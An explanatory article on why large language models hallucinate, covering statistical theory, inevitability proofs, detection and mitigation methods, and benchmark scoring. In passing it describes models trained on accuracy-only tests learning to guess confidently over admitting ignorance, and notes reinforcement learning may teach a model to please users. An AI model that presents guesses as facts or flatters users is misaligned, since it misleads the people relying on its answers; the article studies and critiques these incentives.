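# Reducing and managing hallucinations in large language models

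## What a hallucination is and why language models produce them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is wrong. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its source material does not support. Hallucinations do damage because nothing in their wording distinguishes them from accurate statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained nonexistent court cases they had believed were real.

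### How a model generates text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "Alexa had a tuna", much of the probability might go to "sandwich" and some to "salad". Software draws one of the possible tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, without checking whether the text is true. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a language model is, mathematically, a probability distribution over texts.

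It is tempting to blame the word-by-word procedure, since a model can begin a sentence that has no true ending. Kalai and Vempala point out that this cannot be the statistical cause, because one can rewrite any distribution over whole documents as a series of next-token probabilities without changing it. (They allow that computational limits may make the procedure matter in practice.)

Models acquire their probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge collection of text and adjust its internal parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The text has no labels marking statements as true or false; as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, the model gets only positive examples of fluent language. The result is a base model, which continues a text the way its training data tend to continue. In post-training,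 developers turn the base model into a useful assistant, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, credit post-training with reducing some errors that base models copy from their data, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Other hallucinations remain, partly because most tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know".

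### Factuality, faithfulness, lies and reasoning mistakes

A factuality error is a false claim about the world. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Jeddah, rather than Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia. A faithfulness error departs from a text that the user supplied. In another of the paper's examples, the user supplies a sentence saying that plastic pollution harms marine life and disrupts ocean ecosystems, asks what harm plastic pollution does, and gets an answer about plastic disrupting recycling in cities. That answer may well be true, but it is still a hallucination because the supplied sentence does not support it.

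Researchers do not use the word "hallucination" consistently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

Hallucinating is different from lying. A liar asserts something they believe is false, whereas a model that gives a wrong birthday because the date never appeared in its training data is guessing. The distinction is not always clear. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that identified hallucinations from a model's internal workings or token probabilities, which suggests that the model contained some of the relevant information. But the statistical explanation of hallucination does not require any intent to deceive.

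Reasoning mistakes are harder to classify. A model that outputs 50 for 5 + 5 × 5 (the answer is 30) has misapplied a rule. Alansari and Luqman count this as a logical inconsistency, a type of faithfulness error. Kalai and Vempala treat it separately because arithmetic is systematic. A model can in principle learn from examples the rule that determines the answer, but no rule determines a stranger's birthday. The distinction matters because the two kinds of error need different remedies, even if a user who sees a wrong answer often cannot tell which kind it is.

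### The "is it valid?" problem

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show why a model that learned only from true text will generally still produce some false text. The paper, published in *Nature*, develops the 2025 preprint; three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

Their method is to compare generating text with a job that is in a sense easier: looking at a finished text and deciding whether it is valid. Take all plausible texts and divide them into valid ones and errors, with "I don't know" among the valid. Then build a test in which half the items come from the training distribution, and are therefore valid, while the other half are random errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. If it gives a text a probability above a fixed threshold (one divided by the number of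 possible errors), the text gets the label "valid"; otherwise it gets the label "error". The theorem ties the two jobs together:

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts ÷ number of errors) − calibration gap

The doubling comes from how the test is built. Errors make up half the test, so each false text counts for 1/(2N) of it, where N is the number of errors. The classifier accepts a false text only if the model generates it with a probability above the threshold of 1/N, which is at least twice the text's weight in the test. The classifier rejects valid texts when the model gives each of them a probability at or below the threshold. If the model gives the whole low-probability group the same total probability as the training data do, most of that probability has to fall on errors, because the group contains too few valid texts to account for it.

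Both corrections are small in the cases that matter. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates against two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio lowers the floor on generated errors by about half a percentage point. The calibration gap is the difference between the share of training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does. When a kind of fact has so little pattern that a classifier can only guess at random, the classifier mislabels half the test, and the floor approaches 100%.

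The theorem is useful in practice because statisticians have studied for decades why classifiers fail, and their explanations now also apply to generated text.

### Facts that appear only once

The clearest of these explanations concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern predicts. Kalai and colleagues build on an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. In a large sample, the fraction of observations that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often the next observation will be something new. They call the corresponding fraction of training examples the singleton rate, and show that a calibrated base model hallucinates on arbitrary facts at roughly that rate or more.

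Suppose that 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once. If birthday questions follow the same distribution as the training data, about a fifth of them will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A base model that imitates its training data will still give dates for these people, because the data state birthdays confidently, and a random date is wrong 364 times in 365. We should therefore expect errors on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The model will get Einstein's birthday right, however, because it appears many times in the data. Nearly all country capitals also appear more than once, and models rarely get them wrong.

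The 20% figure is approximate because the formula also subtracts a correction for sample size, which popular versions of this example leave out. With a million training examples, the correction is some 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to below 8%. With a billion, it is half a point. The paper also proves that the bound is nearly tight, since an algorithm can produce a calibrated model with an error rate of little more than 20%.

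Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship experimentally. They trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 film records (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year). As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Stopping at 50% is compatible with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and calibration worsened as such facts became more common. When they repeated as little as 5% of the training examples to deliberately worsen calibration, hallucination fell by up to 40%.

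The bound depends mainly on the assumption that the model is calibrated, which here means that it generates texts of a given kind about as often as they occur in the training data. Calibration in this sense does not concern the confidence that an answer expresses to a user. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes the gap between the two frequencies towards zero, since a model with a large gap could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training has no such tendency. In OpenAI's 2023 measurements on multiple-choice questions, the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated, but the model was less calibrated after reinforcement learning. The bound therefore explains where errors in deployed assistants come from, but does not set a minimum error rate for them.

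The other main assumption, that the training data contain no errors, favors the model, because real corpora contain falsehoods that models reproduce. The theorem also assumes that users' questions resemble the training data, but unusual questions ("What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?") can cause additional errors.

### When the model represents the task poorly

Some hallucinations don't involve rare facts. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, and finding it requires only the word in the question, but in ten trials the model returned 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with answers as high as 7. Models of this type receive the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled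 the word letter by letter and counted reliably. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the difference in results comes from the models rather than the data.

The theorem also covers this case. The error rate of every model of a given design is at least twice the lowest misclassification rate that any model of that design could reach, minus the same corrections. For example, an old-fashioned trigram model predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot use an earlier "She" or "He" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the pronoun is too far back. It therefore errs at least half the time on that pair of sentences, however much text it was trained on.

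Fabricated references also belong in this category, which is a little surprising because scholars advertise their work, so a real article's title usually appears many times across web pages, CVs and other people's bibliographies. The singleton rate, the share of titles that appear only once in the training data, should therefore be low, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must invent titles. They suggest that the cause is limited capacity, since a network has to store titles in the same parameters as everything else it has learned. A plain database of titles would be more reliable, even if it were built entirely from the training data.

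### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala's proof in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" applies to calibrated models. They warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, as the title might suggest, and observe that post-training reduces hallucination but makes models less calibrated.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a much broader claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using a different method, a diagonal argument from set theory. They define a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a "ground truth" function that fixes one correct answer for every input. They list all the models in a given class, in every state of training, and all possible questions. They then define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's output, and so on, which means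 every model gets at least one question wrong. A variant of the argument makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions, and no prompting technique or larger training set helps.

The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the title suggests. Xu and colleagues construct the correct answers after the fact to contradict the models. Nobody has shown that facts about birthdays or drug doses follow this pattern, and the theorem doesn't estimate how often a user would ask a question that triggers a hallucination. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to a model that receives information from an outside source, such as a database. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that errors on some inputs are unavoidable but argues that they need not be frequent.

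In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A system that answers only what a question-and-answer database and a calculator can settle, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never hallucinates. OpenAI concludes more generally that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

The counterexample shows that a model can avoid hallucinating, but it is a very limited system. Two papers from 2026 examine what a model must give up to avoid hallucinating. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that being uncalibrated is not enough within Kalai and Vempala's framework. A model that gives probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, and more data alone does not prevent this. Their proof assumes that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally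 likely to be true. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rule can produce correct sums that were not in its training data.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, assumes that a system can abstain and asks how much it can still answer without error. For a formal theory rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, no computable system can answer "yes" to every provable sentence, answer "no" to every refutable one, and make no errors on any other sentence. An error-free system must therefore abstain on some questions that have a settled answer. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result with no bearing on measured hallucination rates. It does not hold in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition alone.

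Hallucination is therefore inevitable for some systems but not all. Base models that imitate their data well will hallucinate under the stated assumptions, and so will any system that must answer every question in a sufficiently rich domain. A system that may decline to answer can avoid hallucinating, but declining reduces its coverage, the share of questions it answers.

### Which causes yield to which remedies

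Giving a model more knowledge can reduce hallucinations caused by missing facts, but the method matters. A larger training corpus repeats some facts but also adds new ones that appear only once; Kalai and Vempala note that in many datasets the share of items seen once stays constant as the data grow. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can even raise hallucination rates. Supplying the fact with the question, in a document or database record, avoids both problems.

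Sometimes, though, a model fails to produce a fact it already holds. Kim and colleagues propose a simple test, which is to ask the same question in about ten different wordings. If any wording produces the right answer, the knowledge was accessible. If every wording produces a confident error, they call it a confabulation. They re-evaluated 14 published methods on two models and found that mitigation worked far better on the errors that rewording could fix. Confabulations were the hardest to correct even with external knowledge, so adding a document to the input does not guarantee a correct answer.

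Reducing faithfulness errors requires better use of sources, since the information is already in the input. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why such errors must occur, because anyone who can check an output against its source can also discard the outputs that fail. Invented references can be handled the same way, with a library catalogue as the source. Search does not help with letter counting, because the question already contains the answer. The model needs a better procedure, such as spelling the word out.

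Abstaining is the only remedy when a model is asked for a birthday that nobody ever published. This requires a usable estimate of whether the model knows the answer, which can be easier to get than the answer itself. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. Those judgments are imperfect. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues made each of four leading models abstain whenever two of its answers to a factual question disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

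## How mitigation differs from detection, and the full range of methods

The abstention rule from Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* paper combines detection (comparing two answers to see whether they disagree) with mitigation (declining to answer when they do).

A detector is any procedure that scores or labels an output as likely hallucinated without changing it. Detectors may compare several answers, look up claims in a reference source, or read signals from inside the model. A mitigation is any intervention that lowers the number of hallucinations a system produces or delivers, or the harm they do. It may change what the model writes, which answers reach the user, or what people do with them. For example, *From Illusion to Insight* (Kazlaris, Antoniou and colleagues, 2025) recommends that two people sign off on an irreversible action when sources disagree. This rule doesn't change the model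 or its text, but it is a mitigation because it reduces the number of errors that lead to harm.

Detecting hallucinations does not mitigate them unless someone acts on the results, because users still receive the same number of false statements. Warning labels are a borderline case. HILL, an interface that Kazlaris and colleagues describe, displays color-coded confidence scores for a model's answers. The scores do not change the answers, so any benefit depends on whether readers treat the doubtful ones differently.

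### Where the two meet

Many mitigation methods rely on a detector. Alansari and Luqman describe systems that use the detector's result to trigger a document search (Rowen), choose which sentences a second program rewrites (CoNLI), or have the model replace a few risky words while it is still writing (monitoring decoding). Developers can also use a detector before releasing a model. In RAG-HAT, a detector finds errors in a model's answers, GPT-4 rewrites the answers, and developers train the model to prefer the rewritten versions. The trained model can then run without the detector.

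Other mitigations don't depend on a detector. Developers can train on cleaner text, or a system can fetch documents for every question, even those the model would have answered correctly without them. Methods that rely on a detector leave the errors it misses uncorrected and act on correct answers it flags by mistake. Methods that apply to every answer avoid this problem, but their overhead and side effects also affect answers that were already right.

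### What happens to 1,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are false. A detector catches 80% of the false answers but also flags 10% of the correct ones. It flags 80 false answers and 90 correct ones, and misses 20 false ones. More than half of the answers it flags are correct, even though the detector seems fairly accurate, because correct answers outnumber false ones nine to one.

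What users receive depends on what the operator does with the 170 flagged answers:

| Action on flagged answers | Answers delivered | False | Share of delivered answers that are false | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 900 |
| Withhold them | 830 | 20 | 2.4% | 810 |
| Repair them | 1,000 | 49 | 4.9% | 951 |
| Repair them, check again, withhold those that fail | 963 | 26 | 2.7% | 937 |
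| Have a person correct them | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 980 |

Withholding cuts the hallucination rate among delivered answers from 10% to 2.4%. It removes 80 false answers but also 90 correct ones, so accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, falls from 90% to 81%. This trade is worthwhile if a false answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That would easily be true for a medical service, but might not be for a brainstorming tool.

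Repair keeps all 1,000 answers, but its result also depends on the share of flagged errors it fixes and the share of flagged correct answers it damages.

false answers after repair = 20 + 80 × (1 − share fixed) + 90 × share damaged

The table assumes that repair fixes three quarters of the flagged false answers and damages a tenth of the flagged correct ones. That leaves 20 errors that detection missed, 20 that repair failed to fix and 9 that repair introduced. Compared with withholding, users get 141 more correct answers and 29 more false ones. To match withholding's 2.4% error rate, repair would have to fix about 95% of the flagged errors without damaging any correct answers. Damage is a real risk, since Kazlaris and colleagues report that smaller, older models sometimes abandoned correct answers when researchers asked them to reconsider.

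A second check after the repair seems to combine the advantages of both, delivering 963 answers, of which 2.7% are false. These figures depend on the second check being as accurate as the first and its mistakes being independent, which is optimistic. A detector that wrongly flagged a correct answer once may well flag it again. Alansari and Luqman similarly note that methods that measure a model's uncertainty and methods that compare its answers both fail when the model is confidently wrong, so combining them may add little.

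The last row assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes. Even so, 20 false answers get through because the detector didn't flag them, and more than half of the 170 answers reviewed needed no correction.

Earlier mitigation, such as better training or retrieval, reduces the number of false answers that reach the detector. If it halved them to 50, the same detector would catch 40 and flag 95 of the 950 correct answers. Withholding all 135 would leave 865 answers, of which 10 (1.2%) are false. Combining the two methods therefore leaves fewer false answers than using either alone, but the detector becomes less useful. Only 30% of its warnings would be right, compared with 47% before, and withholding flagged answers would be worthwhile only if a false answer did at least about 2.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good. When operators change the model, they should reset the detector's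 threshold and measure its catch rate again, since the errors that remain after better training may be harder to detect.

### Where surveys draw the line

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) separates mitigation from prevention but defines mitigation in two ways. In its rules for sorting studies, mitigation means improving or trimming an output the model has already generated, and prevention means changing the data or training. Later, the paper defines mitigation as anything done after pretraining.

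Some methods fall into different categories under the two definitions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, is prevention under the first and mitigation under the second. Prompts and decoding rules (the rules for choosing each next token) operate after pretraining, so the second definition makes them mitigations, yet the survey lists them under prevention. Fine-tuning on checked data appears in both categories under different names, and the survey cites the same retrieval paper by Ram and colleagues as evidence for both. It is simpler to treat prevention as mitigation that acts early. Otherwise, someone who looks up only "mitigation" will miss some of the methods that need the fewest resources.

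The survey's tables of results also mix detection with mitigation. The main result for fact-checking is a score of 93.42 on a measure of how well a detector separates false statements from true ones, and the result for prompt engineering is the same kind of score. Neither score measures how many false statements the method removed. The evidence for adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately misleading inputs, comes from the small-image collections MNIST and CIFAR10. The tables are a useful list of methods and their limits, but they cannot show which method works best. Lamba and colleagues give abstention and human oversight no category of their own. They briefly discuss prompts that tell a model to answer only when it is sure and systems that pass low-confidence cases to people, and they list abstention and oversight among the things a good benchmark should test. Their final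 selection contains just 30 studies, partly because they excluded 58 whose full text they could not obtain.

Kazlaris and colleagues offer a much broader taxonomy, built on 221 studies. They sort methods by mechanism into six categories: training, changes to the model's architecture, prompts, checks after generation, interpretability, and agents (systems in which one or more models plan, use tools and review their work in several steps). They describe the interpretability category as mainly detection and acknowledge that such methods do not usually change outputs on their own. But the category also includes techniques that change outputs by shifting a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Other techniques that edit activations appear under architecture. Abstention and human review have no category of their own and appear mainly in the advice on deployment, although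 they are among the most direct ways to keep a false answer from a user.

Alansari and Luqman distinguish the two tasks more explicitly. They define detection as finding hallucinated outputs and mitigation as modifying the model so that it responds accurately. Taken literally, this definition of mitigation excludes withholding an answer or sending it to a person, since neither modifies the model. Their four categories of mitigation are prompts, retrieval, reasoning, and changes to the model through training or decoding. These categories overlap, and one system, RARR, belongs to all four. RARR looks for evidence after the model has answered and edits unsupported claims. Alansari and Luqman also describe repair as a step that follows mitigation, although RARR is a repair method. Reinforcement learning, activation changes and referral to a person have no headings of their own, and abstention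 appears mostly as something a model learns during fine-tuning.

A 2024 survey by Tonmoy and colleagues predates these three. Alansari and Luqman summarize its categories as prompt engineering, retrieval, self-refinement and decoding. That summary is probably too narrow, because Lamba and colleagues say the survey also covers methods that act on data and training. None of the four categories covers abstention or referral to a person.

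None of the surveys has a category for scoring incentives, the points that tests award for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". Kazlaris and colleagues come closest by calling for measures that take uncertainty into account, but they treat scoring as a way to evaluate mitigation. If developers tune their models to do well on tests that reward guessing, changing the scoring is itself a mitigation.

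Surveys also define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations differently. Kazlaris and colleagues use "intrinsic" for factuality errors and "extrinsic" for faithfulness errors. Alansari and Luqman use "intrinsic" for output that contradicts its source and "extrinsic" for output that adds something the source does not contain. Methods described as reducing "intrinsic hallucinations" may therefore address different errors in different papers.

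### The methods a complete survey must cover

The table below fills these gaps. Its third column covers only the system in use, since almost any training method can use a detector beforehand to select or label examples.

| Method | Where it acts | Needs a detector in use? | Errors it mainly addresses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Before and during pretraining | No | Factuality errors from false, missing or rare facts | Expensive preparation; filters may remove useful repetition |
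| Fine-tuning | After pretraining | No | Both kinds, depending on the examples | Reliable examples; computing; unfamiliar facts can backfire |
| Reinforcement learning | After pretraining | No, but training needs a way to score answers | Both kinds, including confident guesses | Human or automated feedback; the model may learn to please users |
| Retrieval | Before or during the answer | No, though a detector can trigger it | Factuality errors from missing or outdated facts | Search time; longer inputs; upkeep of sources; poor documents add errors |
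| Prompting and decoding | In the input, or as the model chooses words | Usually not | Faithfulness errors; some factuality errors | Usually cheap; results vary with wording, settings and task |
| Activation changes | Inside the model as it writes | No, but developers must first find which activations to change | Factuality errors, mainly where the model holds the fact | Access to the model's internals; possible loss of helpfulness |
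| Verification and repair | After a draft, before delivery | Yes, unless the system revises every draft | Both kinds, if suitable evidence exists | Extra model calls; delay; damage to correct statements |
| Abstention | In place of an answer | Yes, or a model trained to judge its own knowledge | Both kinds, especially facts nobody can supply | Lower coverage |
| Human referral | Before delivery or before someone acts | Yes, unless people review everything | Both kinds, especially where harm is severe | Staff time; delay; reviewers' mistakes |
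| Scoring incentives | In the tests that guide development | No | Guesses presented as facts | New tests; agreement to use them; lower scores for models that guess |

Retrieval changes the kind of errors a model makes as well as the number. When the system retrieves the right document, the model no longer has to supply the fact from its training, but it still has to report the document faithfully. Retrieval can remove a factuality error and introduce a faithfulness error in the same answer, which is one reason to combine it with a check on the draft.

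The methods also incur costs at different times. Training methods are expensive up front but, as Kazlaris and colleagues observe, add little to the cost of each answer. Prompts and simple decoding rules are the fastest to run. Retrieval adds a search and more text to process, a verifier typically adds another pass through a model, and each round of self-correction adds further cost. A company that answers millions of simple questions may therefore prefer to pay for training once, while a law firm with a few hundred difficult questions can afford to check every draft.

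Limited access to the model narrows the choice of methods further. An organization that rents a model over the internet usually cannot change its pretraining data or activations, and can fine-tune it only if the vendor offers that service. It can still supply documents, write better prompts, check drafts, withhold answers and refer cases to people. It can also penalize wrong answers in its own tests when choosing between models, but it has little influence over the public tests that developers compete on. A developer that trains its model to abstain may fall behind rivals on those tests while lucky guesses earn credit.

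## Measuring improvement without rewarding guesses

Most tests rank models by accuracy, which scores both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero. A model therefore loses nothing by guessing, and even a random guess at someone's birthday might earn a point. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that however little a model knows, abstaining is never its best choice on a test that marks answers only as right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining.

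Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how much this can distort a ranking. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first, although it gave more than three and a half times as many wrong answers.

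Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential tests, including the science exam GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even there guessing may score higher. Under its grading instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a "fair" reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Adding one more hallucination test to such a collection changes little, because a model that abstains more often scores higher on the new test but lower on the others.

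Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. This is useful, but it does not measure hallucination, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence in each answer has a calibration error of zero.

### When answering pays

The classic remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

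p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p × (1 + L) − L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when this is positive, which means when p is greater than

t = L ÷ (1 + L)

| Penalty L | Threshold t |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With L = 3, for example, a model that is right three times in four earns three points and loses three, so 75% is the break-even point. Giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer has the same effect without negative marks. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so the two schemes reward the same decisions.

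The break-even figure in the 1,000-answer example above also follows from the formula. A flagged answer there had a 53% chance of being right, and t exceeds 53% when L is above about 1.1.

The formula does not determine L, which depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. As Kalai and colleagues point out, making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity limit. Many tests that penalize errors use L = 1, which encourages a model to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. That penalty may suit a quiz, but it is far too lenient for questions about drug doses. Developers can also use the formula as a reward in reinforcement learning, so the choice of L can affect training as well as testing.

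### Stating the penalty in the question

Evaluators have usually applied such penalties only when scoring answers, without telling the model about them. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, in which each question comes with its scoring rule, much as students usually know how an exam treats wrong answers. For L = 1, the added text could state that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For L = 0, it could instruct the model to make its best guess.

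The ranking of the two OpenAI models reversed when the instructions said that only correct answers counted and invited a best guess. GPT-5-mini then abstained on 1.5% of questions and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate in the ordinary test because it abstained more often.

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scoring rules affect the case for adopting a mitigation, using four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). The mitigation was the two-answer abstention rule described earlier, with each model judging whether its own answers to a SimpleQA question agreed. The table shows the results when the question included no scoring rule. The paper gives the share of correct answers and the score at L = 1. The other columns were calculated from these by subtraction, so they may be off by a point or two.

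| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The mitigation lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 points and its rate of wrong answers by about 30 points. This improves its overall score if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least about a quarter of the credit for a correct one. A ranking by accuracy alone would count only the 7-point loss, and all four models would have dropped.

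With an open rubric, the mitigation improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. GPT-5's score at L = 1 rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

The penalty and its announcement have separate effects. With a hidden penalty of L = 1, the mitigation raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, so a penalty is enough to reward abstention even when the model is not told about it. Announcing the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score even without the mitigation, from 0.05 to 0.18.

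The other advantage of an open rubric is that the mitigation no longer lowers accuracy, the score at L = 0, but the evidence for this is weaker. Abstaining makes no sense when wrong answers carry no penalty, so for that condition Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The four models gained only one or two points, and the gain comes from the second attempt and has little to do with admitting ignorance.

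At the higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the mitigation, so a program that always output "I don't know" would have beaten them. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though it was instructed to answer only if it was more than 75% confident. The models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

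Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, which limits their proposal. A model may abstain sensibly when a question includes a penalty but guess when it doesn't. Ordinary closed tests are closer to real use in this respect. With suitable penalties for each question, they could also measure whether a model can work out for itself how serious an error would be, though comparing different harms is difficult. An operator who knows the stakes can add a threshold to the instructions that accompany every question, but the negative scores suggest that the model may not follow it. A scheme with three outcomes also has no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912", which may be more useful to a reader than a flat assertion or a refusal.

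### Knowing more and abstaining more

A widely used test with a penalty is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. As described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, it began with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without documents or search. (Benchmarks such as HalluHard test models that can search the web, and legal research has benchmarks of its own.) The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Three measures follow:

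- accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score is the L = 1 rule on a scale from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model answers correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are false.

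This denominator can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 wrong answers out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it abstained on, it still gives the same 10 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate rises to 10 ÷ 20, or 50%.

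The current leader is an example of this. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best net score, 67, and the best accuracy, 79%. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the model answered 12% of questions wrongly. It gave no correct answer to 21% of questions, and more than half of those got a wrong answer. The implied hallucination rate is 12 ÷ 21, or roughly 57%, though the published figures are rounded and the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

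Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its wrong answers therefore make up at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable's share or less. But it must also answer fewer questions correctly than Fable, either because it lacks the knowledge or because it declines more often. Settings of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, Carbon would have scored above 64 if it had answered more than about two thirds of the questions correctly.

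Which kind of model is better depends on L. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical cautious model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a 4% hallucination rate, so it gets 1.6% of all questions wrong. Scores are per 100 questions.

| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Hypothetical cautious model | 60 | 58 | 55 | 46 |

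Fable scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.8 times the credit for a correct one, and the cautious model scores higher when the penalty is larger. The comparison assumes that neither model changes its answers as the penalty rises. If Fable abstained more when told of a high penalty, it would do better than the table suggests, and an open rubric would measure this effect.

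A low hallucination rate is weak evidence by itself that a model is good. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, ranks third on that list at 8%. A model that small cannot store many specialist facts, so it probably declines most of the questions. A program that declined all of them would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. When Jackson and colleagues published the first scores in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so the program would have come fourth.

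The best of those 36 was Claude 4.1 Opus, with a net score of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%. About 31% of its answers must therefore have been wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of just under half. The question set has since changed, so the comparison with Fable 5.2 is rough, but the leading score has risen by more than 60 points in a year because models have more knowledge. The leading model is no less likely to guess when it lacks the answer. Fable 5.2's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, showed the same split in June 2026, coming first on net score and accuracy but only 15th on avoiding hallucinations, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

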